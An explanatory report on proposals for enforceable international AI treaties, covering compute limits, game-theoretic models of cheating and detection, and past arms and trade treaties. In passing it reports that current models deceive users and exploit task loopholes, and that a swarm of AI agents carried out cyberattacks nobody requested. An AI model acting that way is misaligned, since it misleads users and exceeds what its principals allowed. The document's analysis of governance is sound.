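# Enforceable international AI treaties: sanctions, embargoes and collective security against unsafe development

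## What an enforceable AI treaty is and what it would forbid

An enforceable AI treaty would be an agreement in which states accept limits on building the most capable AI systems and agree in advance to penalties for breaking those limits. No such treaty exists, but researchers and campaign groups have published proposals since 2023. One of the most detailed, from November 2025, includes measures ranging from a cap on computing power to military action against facilities that exceed it.

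A treaty binds only the states that join it, and it is harder to enforce than a domestic law. Police and courts can act against a company that breaks a national law whether or not the company accepts their authority. When a state breaks a treaty, it is up to other states to respond. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such action. States still keep to treaties much of the time, because they often prefer the treaty to having none. A treaty is harder to sustain when one member would do better by secretly breaking it.

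### What enforcement consists of

Enforcing a treaty requires obligations precise enough that a violation is clear, a way to detect violations, a penalty, and someone able and willing to impose it. If any one of these is missing, the others are of little use. A heavy penalty won't deter cheating that can't be detected, and even perfect surveillance won't help if no government will act on the violations it reveals.

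A pledge to "develop AI responsibly" is too vague, because hardly any conduct plainly violates it. Arms-control negotiators have often used numerical limits instead. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite this precedent in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and argue that a numerical limit prevents disputes over wording. Their paper, the November 2025 draft, was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

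The MIRI draft contains all four elements. It imposes a duty through numerical limits and uses monitored data centres and inspections to detect violations. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a state has five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. The consequences of a confirmed violation range from extra monitoring and the surrender of hardware to sanctions and, at the extreme, cyber or military attack. The parties themselves would have to carry all of this out.

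An enforceable treaty would differ from the voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out that it creates no legally binding rules. A company that leaves the accord breaks no law, and the accord places no duty on any other state.

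### Why the limits fall on hardware

Superintelligence is hard to ban because nobody can measure it in advance. The MIRI draft defines it as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and it would be too late to test for that afterwards. Scher and colleagues therefore presume that anyone who exceeds the draft's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose. An accuser has to prove only that the limits were exceeded, not what the developer intended, so the treaty depends on those limits.

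The limits are on computing power. Developers train a modern AI system with an automated process that runs through enormous amounts of data and adjusts billions of internal numbers until the system performs well. The computing involved is usually measured by counting arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Systems trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, but the link is loose, and critics of compute limits object that it is only an observed pattern, not a law of nature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that even supporters describe a compute threshold as an "initial filter" for finding models that might be dangerous. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

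Compute is physical, which makes it easier to detect than code that fits on a memory stick. A frontier training run, which produces one of the most capable models of its day, uses thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. Only a few firms operate at each critical step of the supply chain for those chips. A building that holds 100,000 of them can be identified by its footprint and electricity use.

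### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft lets anyone train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer's government must report the run before it starts and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors must approve the run, which may use only training methods from an approved list. Above 10^24, the draft bans training, though exceptions could be made for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Running existing models stays legal.

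The ban would cover kinds of systems that are already common. Scher and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek-V3, an openly released Chinese model, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and counted between 50 and 100 models above the threshold by mid-2025. They set the threshold below the level at which they expect danger, to leave a margin for error. Because nobody can recall models whose weights are already on the internet, a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training that developers give a finished model to improve or redirect it.

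A separate hardware limit would require any connected cluster of chips with more capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to sit in a declared facility open to monitoring. Capacity is measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100 chip, which performs up to 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. States would have 120 days to find and register all clusters above the limit, and would update the register every 90 days. They could not split a cluster into smaller pieces to avoid the limit.

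The threshold is 16 chips because a cluster small enough to stay off the register would be too slow to be a practical way of breaking the ban. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about half its maximum because chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, 16 chips perform 8 × 10^15 a second. At that rate, 10^24 operations would take 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or just under four years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast.

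Larger clusters are another matter. The times below use the same assumption of 5 × 10^14 operations per chip.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Ease of finding it, as judged by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 7 to 8 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 23 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 2 to 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
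| 100,000 | Under 6 hours | Easy |

The thousand-chip row is the worrying one. At 2025 prices, such a cluster costs roughly $30 million. It could exceed the ban's compute threshold in about three weeks, and the drafters are unsure that anyone would find it. The threshold is low enough to leave some margin, since the same chips would need more than six years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The margin is smaller for the post-training cap, because sixteen unregistered chips could reach 10^23 FLOP in under five months. The register would therefore do little to stop someone from illegally upgrading an existing open model, and the treaty would have to rely on chip-sales monitoring and whistleblowers.

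### Why the draft also restricts research

All of these figures assume that training methods don't improve, but they do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run at the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP would yield what a run at the ban threshold of 10^24 yields at the start. The cluster limit erodes even faster in practice. To give the same protection, it would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years, and by the third year it would be smaller than a single H100. Regulators would then have to police home computers, which the drafters consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

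Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold, according to the same estimate. So the draft restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains unrestricted. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but defend it as necessary to keep the compute limits meaningful. It is also the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because ideas can't be detected by their electricity use.

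The drafters' focus on training also rests on an outdated assumption. As of August 2025, running existing models did not seem to speed up AI research much. The drafters wrote that if a model could substantially automate that research, a treaty would also have to control the running of models, which is more intrusive. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes something close to that has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes AI as advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are helping to build their successors. By the drafters' reasoning, a treaty signed now would need tighter terms than the one they published.

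### Milder treaties

Prohibition is the strictest of several proposed approaches. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set compute thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, and they differ even more in the rules that would apply above them. Some would require safety tests and security standards, while others would let only a single international laboratory build the largest models. Domestic laws have so far set thresholds at or above the top of this range and imposed lighter requirements. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models above 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26.

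Scholefield and colleagues favour a conditional treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. MIRI also expects states to proceed gradually, beginning with a US-Chinese promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then adding advance notice of major training runs, and only later binding limits.

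A treaty with softer terms still needs enforcement. A state can break a reporting duty by training in secret, and finding a secret run takes the same inspectors and the same knowledge of where the chips are, whether the treaty bans the run or only requires the state to report it. A conditional pause is in one respect harder to enforce than a flat ban. A flat ban can use a FLOP count, which is crude but which two hostile governments can agree on. A pause triggered by "unacceptable risk" depends on tests of what a model can do, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs such tests, has said they cannot yet certify that a system is safe. A government whose leading company was ordered to stop would therefore have ample grounds to dispute the order.

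### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Until this year, the main advocates of such limits were outside the companies building frontier AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of those companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, as did Amodei. The signatories want the means to slow down but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reason is that competitive pressure keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone.

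Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, proposing independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He cited the speed of progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay or its general direction within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, 2026).

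None of these executives has endorsed anything like the MIRI draft. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting, and in November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Pacing is a milder proposal, but Leicht and Singer note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that the industry has not agreed on what it would consist of, and that the science of verifying it is at an early stage. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer suspect that Beijing may reconsider if Chinese companies start to see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

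### Whether the danger justifies it

Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. They argue that engineers do not write an AI system's goals into it, and that nobody can read those goals from the billions of numbers that training produces. Today's models already deceive users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts, and the group sees no sign that anyone will solve the harder problem of superintelligence in time. For readers who find this overstated, they add that even a 10% chance of extinction would be far beyond what governments tolerate from nuclear power. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The survey shows that the worry is not fringe, but it does not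 measure the risk, since nobody has a track record at forecasting events of this kind.

Opponents object for different reasons. Some doubt the danger, or think companies can manage it by themselves. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued in September that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and suspected the companies of seeking rules that suit them. Amodei accepts that the danger is serious but rejects the remedy. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build the technology, that its benefits in medicine and elsewhere are too large to forgo, and that a halt could give authoritarian states the lead. Scher and colleagues quote him as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10 and 25%, so people can evidently give similar odds and still want opposite policies.

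The drafters acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors and create powers that a government could abuse. They would accept these drawbacks only for a halt that covers everyone, because they estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei similarly argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, unless China slows down too.

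## When states gain by cheating, and how large a penalty must be

Two governments can both want a limit on AI and still break it if each expects to do better by building in secret while the other waits. Whether a penalty can deter them depends on how much a state would gain by cheating and how soon the others would find out and respond. Game theorists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in the context of nuclear weapons and pollution, and several have recently extended that work to AI.

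### A single decision to cheat

Suppose a state decides just once whether to break a treaty. Cheating would bring it a gain G, and there is a probability p that the other parties will impose a penalty costing it S. The penalty deters the state only if

p × S > G.

If a secret training run is worth $100 billion to a state and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty has to cost the state more than $400 billion to deter it. The chance of a penalty depends on enforcement as well as detection. If inspectors have an even chance of finding the run, and governments have an even chance of agreeing to act on the finding, the chance of a penalty is already down to one in four.

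The rule assumes that the cheater keeps what it gained. If the others can take the gain away, for example by seizing the chips and the finished model, the additional penalty needed falls from $400 billion to $300 billion. This is a reason to make violators surrender hardware, as the MIRI draft does. Confiscation works less well for knowledge, because nobody can take back a training method that engineers have already learned.

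Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, expresses the same rule in words, arguing that because perfect verification is impossible, the aim should be to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying becomes the rational choice. This rule is hard to apply because the relevant G is the cheater's own estimate, which outsiders can only guess. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting military supremacy may value it so highly that no available penalty is large enough to deter it.

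### Cheating in a continuing relationship

States deal with each other repeatedly, so they can also punish cheating by ending cooperation. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had cheated. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates it with nuclear weapons. A state loses 1 by building them, and a state that has them alone can take 2 from its rival. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it gets 1 and its rival gets −2. If both build, each gets −1. Each state is better off by 1 if it builds, whatever the other does, so both build.

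Suppose the two states face this choice every quarter. Each receives R per quarter while both show restraint. A cheater receives T per quarter until the other side detects it, which takes L quarters. The treaty then collapses, and each state receives P in every later quarter. A discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how much a state values the next quarter compared with this one.

Restraint is worth R/(1 − d) in total. Cheating is worth T for the first L quarters and P afterwards, which adds up to [T(1 − d^L) + P × d^L]/(1 − d). Restraint pays if the first total is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

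d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. With d = 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.53 after six quarters and 0.48 after seven, so the treaty holds if detection takes no more than six quarters. If T rises to 20, the right-hand side becomes 17/19, or 0.895, and detection must take no more than one quarter.

A discount factor of 0.9 per quarter describes a fairly impatient government, which values a benefit a year away at about two-thirds of the same benefit today. A more patient one, with d = 0.97, would tolerate slower detection:

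| Payoff from undetected cheating (T) | Longest detection time, d = 0.9 | Longest detection time, d = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 quarters | 22 quarters |
| 10 | 2 quarters | 8 quarters |
| 20 | 1 quarter | 3 quarters |
| 25 | Under 1 quarter | 2 quarters |

Extra penalties can make up for slow detection, but they have to be heavy. With T = 20 and d = 0.9, deterring cheating that goes undetected for six quarters means lowering P from 1 to −12. The other states would have to impose a loss of 13 per quarter indefinitely, more than four times what the cheater was gaining from the treaty.

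All this relies on the relationship continuing. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each quarter that something outside the treaty ends the relationship, such as a third country building superintelligence first. The future then counts for less. This lowers d to an effective 0.81, and the six quarters in the first example shrink to three. A known end date is worse still. Both sides cheat in the last round because they have no future cooperation to lose. Expecting this, they also cheat in the round before, and so on back to the first.

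Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled this problem for the research organisation RAND. In their model, artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, arrives once and ends the game. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the steady returns from ordinary progress then matter more than the gains from reaching AGI first. By the same reasoning, the threat of future retaliation weakens as AGI gets closer. In the models in Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China start out sabotaging each other, and repeating the game makes the rivalry less stable.

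### When the cheater wins before the penalty arrives

The formula above assumes that the cheater is eventually punished. If the cheater can first gain an irreversible lead, the punishment never happens, and its size is irrelevant. In that case, patience makes cheating more attractive, because a patient government cares more about permanent victory as well as future punishment.

In this case, deterrence depends on breakout time, the time a state would need from the start of a violation to obtain what the treaty forbids. Other states have to detect the violation and act on it within that time. A 1989 US government assessment of nuclear verification divided the work into collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. If breakout takes eight months, finding a secret data centre in month five does not deter anyone when governments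 then argue about it until month nine.

The hardware figures give a rough sense of the time available. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under eight months, and 100,000 would do it in about 23 days. A delay of six quarters, which looked tolerable above, would be far too long in either case. The safety margin in the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP limit would leave other states some time after a violation began, but nobody knows how much, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take.

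Gan (2026) calculated in *Agreements Have a Clock* what these delays would mean for a pause between two AI powers, one six months behind the other. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, which is how long the leader has to notice and restart. Catching up takes twice the original lag because about four-fifths of the follower's progress at first comes from picking up the leader's advances, and there is less left to pick up as the gap closes.

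In Gan's worked example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out without a timely response. A successful breakout gains 0.7 over compliance, while detection lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2, from 3.2 to 1.0. By the one-shot rule, a 32% chance of detection (0.7/2.2) is enough to deter cheating.

At a 32% chance of detection, a calculating government stops expecting to gain from cheating, but one that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring by Gan's formula. In the example, neither country would pay for even twice as much, because the cost would use up its gains from the pause. A treaty that deters calculating governments can therefore still leave the world badly exposed to a reckless one.

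The time available also shrinks as the pause continues. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips, with compute doubling every six months, so a later breakout goes faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. In month 19 it drops below 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed then costs more than the pause is worth. If the leader needs two months to restart after a warning, the pause reaches that point in month 11. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to almost 32 months, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. A treaty that also capped the number of chips would slow this decline, which is an argument for limiting hardware as well as training.

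Gan chose these payoffs as illustrations, not estimates. The example also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation it isn't, at least if winning means being first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts. A follower that overtakes slows down because it has nobody left to copy, and the leader still reaches that level first after restarting on schedule. For overtaking to be decisive, the follower would have to use its temporary lead before the leader recovered, for example to launch a military or cyber attack.

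Faster detection helps under any of these assumptions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements checked almost in real time. Under such an agreement, a cheater would have to complete its decisive move before the others could react, perhaps within hours.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The analysis so far assumes that each state would rather cheat on a partner that complies than comply itself. That may be wrong for a technology that could kill the winner too. States may instead face a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to go after rabbits will do the same. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that competition over AI is more like a stag hunt than a race, because both countries would benefit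 from preventing dangerous mistakes.

Abraham and colleagues give an exact condition for telling the two games apart. Let A be the value of building AGI first and B the value of coming second. Let x be the chance that a country moving at normal speed still comes first when its rival cuts back on safety to go faster, and c the cost to each country of the extra danger. If both move at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

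(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c,

and a stag hunt if c is larger. Suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 2, and speeding up raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. The extra chance is worth a quarter of 8, or 2. A government that puts the added danger above 2 would rather not speed up if its rival doesn't.

In a stag hunt, a state that trusts its partner to hold back has no temptation to cheat, so a treaty needs to provide assurance rather than penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating. How much assurance a state needs depends on how badly it fares if it holds back and the other races. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to a state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and being the only one to hold back 0. The state should hold back if it is at least 50% confident that the other will. If holding back alone is worth −7 instead, it needs to be 89% confident. Inspections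 can provide that confidence even if nobody intends to cheat. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues for verification partly on this ground, saying it can give countries greater confidence that others are keeping their commitments.

A less hopeful possibility is what game theorists call deadlock, in which both sides prefer a race over mutual restraint. Each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a deadlock if the risk of disaster is left out. Two careless players then do better than two careful ones, with total expected payoffs in the ratio 68 to 59. Careful play becomes better for both only when carelessness carries more than about a 13% chance of losing everything. Governments that put the danger below such a threshold have no reason to negotiate restraint. Dodge and Hochberg (2026),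 in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control outright and stress how much AI could add to a state's power.

### Whether restraint is rational for both powers

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the legal and security website Just Security, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that states can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. If they are right about both, a treaty mostly has to reassure two governments that already have reason to comply. Their conclusion is plausible under some conditions, but it depends on how each government sees the danger, its own position and its rival.

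Both governments would have to fear losing control of AI more than they fear coming second. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model states that either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If both care less, they race despite knowing the risk. Between these extremes, the result can be a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause only if the other does, or a case in which the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races to overtake it. Some of the paper's contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, yet they see limited room for a moratorium at present. They think that room is growing as experts and the public become more worried. Beijing's dismissal of the September warnings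 as fearmongering suggests that the two governments don't yet share that worry, at least in public.

A second difficulty is that the two powers are not in the same position. According to *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In Gan's model, the pause can last until month 19 if the stakes are equal. If the leader expects 55% of the control over AI's future instead of half, the follower gains less by cooperating, and the limit falls to month 11. At 60%, it falls to month 3. A deal that locked in a large American lead might therefore be the first to fail, even if it suited Washington best.

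Writers disagree about whether a close race makes cooperation easier. An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because cooperation preserves the balance of power. Roussel and colleagues find that racing is hardest to avoid when rivals are nearly equal, since a small burst of speed could decide the outcome. In Gan's example, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement at the baseline monitoring cost. Both views can be right, because equal rivals may have the most to gain from a truce but also the least time to detect a violation.

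Martin and Kelly have better grounds for confidence in verification of large data centres than of mid-sized clusters or research into training methods. Their two-country framing also leaves out everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing a halt globally, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Restraint may stop being rational for the two countries as a third power approaches their level.

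### Penalties that nobody wants to impose

A threat deters cheating only if the potential cheater believes the others will carry it out. The economist Scott Barrett made this central to the study of environmental treaties. According to Gan's summary of Barrett's 2003 book, such treaties work when their terms make participation and compliance self-enforcing. This means that no member would gain by leaving or cheating, given how the others would respond, and that the others would choose to respond that way once a member had left or cheated.

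The second requirement is hard to meet. In Barrett's models, treaties with many members tend to survive mainly when the members gain little from cooperating. If one country leaves a valuable pollution treaty, the others could punish it by polluting more, but that would also hurt them. They mostly keep limiting their pollution, and the country that left benefits without contributing. Two superpowers have less of this problem, because neither can leave the work to the other. The problem returns once a treaty needs dozens of states to enforce it, and trade measures against outsiders are one way to make staying out costly.

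Even when a treaty has only two members, they are tempted to forgive a breach. In the example with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the agreed punishment is to let the treaty collapse, which gives both sides 1 per quarter. Renegotiating would return both to 3, so after a breach, forgiveness is better for the victim as well as the cheater. But a cheater that expects forgiveness collects 5 per quarter until detection and then goes back to 3. It loses nothing by cheating, so the threat of collapse doesn't deter it.

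One solution is a punishment that benefits the punisher. The cheater could return to normal terms after a period of tighter limits or compensation payments, during which its partner receives more than usual. Suppose the cheater gets 0 and the victim 5 per quarter during this period, before both return to 3. With d = 0.9, it would take five quarters of repayment to make a year of undetected cheating unprofitable. The victim has no reason to waive the punishment, and the cheater has a reason to accept it, because refusing would leave it in the collapsed treaty with 1 per quarter permanently. Surrendered chips could serve as repayment if they went to the injured parties, but giving them to a rival's AI programme would work against the treaty's aim of limiting AI.

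The most obvious punishment for breaking an AI pause is to restart the race, but the danger of AI makes this threat less believable. A government that restarts regains some of its strategic position, but pays for the development and adds to the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's main example, restarting is worth it, by 1.2 to 0.8. Gan then tried the much higher risk in the scenario behind the model, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. Safety research during the pause eventually makes a race survivable enough for the threat to work, but at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement holds only from about month six to month ten.

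Abraham and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that one reckless developer creates as much danger as two. If so, joining a race that has already begun adds no risk, and the threat to do so is always believable. They list this assumption among their model's limitations. If a second racer does make disaster more likely, a treaty needs a penalty that doesn't involve building more dangerous AI. Governments can impose sanctions and chip embargoes without resuming the race the treaty was meant to stop, but they lose trade and sales by doing so, and sanctions have a mixed record of changing what governments do.

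## How treaties with and without enforcement have fared

Game theory predicts that a treaty demanding a real sacrifice will fail unless states would lose more than they gain by breaking it. Past treaties provide mixed evidence for this prediction. Some had penalties that had little effect, while the ban on landmines has no penalties and most of its members have complied with it for more than 25 years.

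### What the statistics show

More than 250,000 international treaties exist, and researchers have measured the effects of very few. In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Toronto, published the first systematic review of that research, covering 53 treaties, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 11 databases, checked 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies. Only about 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies, co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

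The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, so the team made the results comparable by converting each into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by a measure of its uncertainty. A high Z-statistic means that an effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't mean that the effect is large.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. A few seem to have done harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child later had more child labour, possibly because repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

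The team also compared four features of treaty design: transparency (sharing information), oversight (monitoring), complaints procedures and enforcement. It defined enforcement as a specific sanction that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose, such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, but in other areas it was the only one of the four features associated with better results.

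This review provides the best statistical evidence that penalties help, but that evidence is limited. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties. None of the other 28, which include every security treaty in the review, had them. The finding that enforcement helps outside trade therefore rests on two environmental treaties. The review also leaves out bilateral treaties such as the US-Soviet nuclear agreements, which are the closest precedent for a deal between Washington and Beijing.

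The team had already planned a comparison by enforcement mechanism in the study's published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*. This makes the finding more credible than if it had come from searching the data for patterns. But the protocol's definition of enforcement was looser than Poirier's, because it included "naming and shaming".

Governments choose which treaties include penalties, and researchers can't assign them at random, so even a larger sample of existing treaties couldn't fully separate the effect of a penalty clause from governments' reasons for agreeing to it. Enforcement will look more effective than it is if governments accept penalties only where they already expect to comply, and less effective than it is if they insist on penalties where the temptation to cheat is strongest.

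The same caution applies to two other findings. Treaties negotiated among a handful of countries seemed to do better than those with a hundred or more. This is mildly encouraging for a US-Chinese agreement, although the small groups may have been more like-minded to begin with. Studies also found larger effects around the time of signing than after ratification, and none from a treaty's entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave, but governments may instead be agreeing to what they were already about to do.

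The review's finding that oversight showed no benefit may not apply to treaties built on inspections, because oversight in human rights treaties usually means a committee that reads governments' own reports. Having inspectors count missiles is a much stricter check, and few arms treaties have gone that far. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how members check on each other. Nearly 40% provide no oversight. Others let members raise concerns or ask them to report on themselves, and only the strictest give an independent body access to verify the reports.

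States made 17 new agreements of the strictest kind in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The United States and Russia abandoned their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and New START, which capped their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues say that verification needs mutual trust, but also that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating. The second explanation is more convincing, because states that trust each other have little reason to pay for inspectors.

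### Seven treaties compared

Individual cases show more clearly than averages how penalties work or fail. The seven below range from a promise with no means of enforcement to a court-like system that authorises retaliation.

| Treaty | Duty | Checks | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Limit battleships and aircraft carriers | No inspections | None | Main limits held for over a decade; members cheated on ship size; Japan left |
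| Kellogg-Briand Pact (1928) | Renounce war as a tool of policy | None | None | Japan, Italy and Germany invaded other countries |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No biological weapons | No inspections | Complaint to the Security Council | Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Destroy chemical weapons and make no more | Declarations and inspections | Loss of membership rights; referral to the UN | Members destroyed declared stockpiles; Syria kept using chemical weapons |
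| World Trade Organization (1995) | Keep to agreed tariffs and trade rules | Complaints heard by panels | Authorised trade retaliation | Most losing governments complied; appeals broke down in 2019 |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Emission limits for industrialised countries | Reported and reviewed emissions | Shortfall plus 30% off the next allowance | Canada left before any penalty |
| Landmine ban (1997) | Destroy anti-personnel mines and never use them | Annual self-reporting | None | Over 160 members joined; five began leaving in 2025 |

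### Treaties without penalties

The Kellogg-Briand Pact is the usual example of a treaty with no means of enforcement. Fifteen states signed it in Paris in 1928, and more than 60 had joined by the late 1930s. It didn't define war, which let Japan describe its seizure of Manchuria in 1931 as an "incident". The United States responded by refusing to recognise the conquest, and Japan did not withdraw. Allied prosecutors later relied on the pact at Nuremberg to charge German leaders with waging aggressive war, but they could do so only because Germany had been defeated.

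The Washington Naval Treaty had no penalties either, and it did much better. Five naval powers scrapped dozens of warships, finished and unfinished, and largely stopped building battleships for more than a decade. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could see, so each navy could be fairly sure how many the others had. A ship's weight was harder to judge from outside, and navies cheated on it. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cites naval historians who found that Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20%. The US carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each came to about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, which the US Navy justified with a clause allowing 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack.

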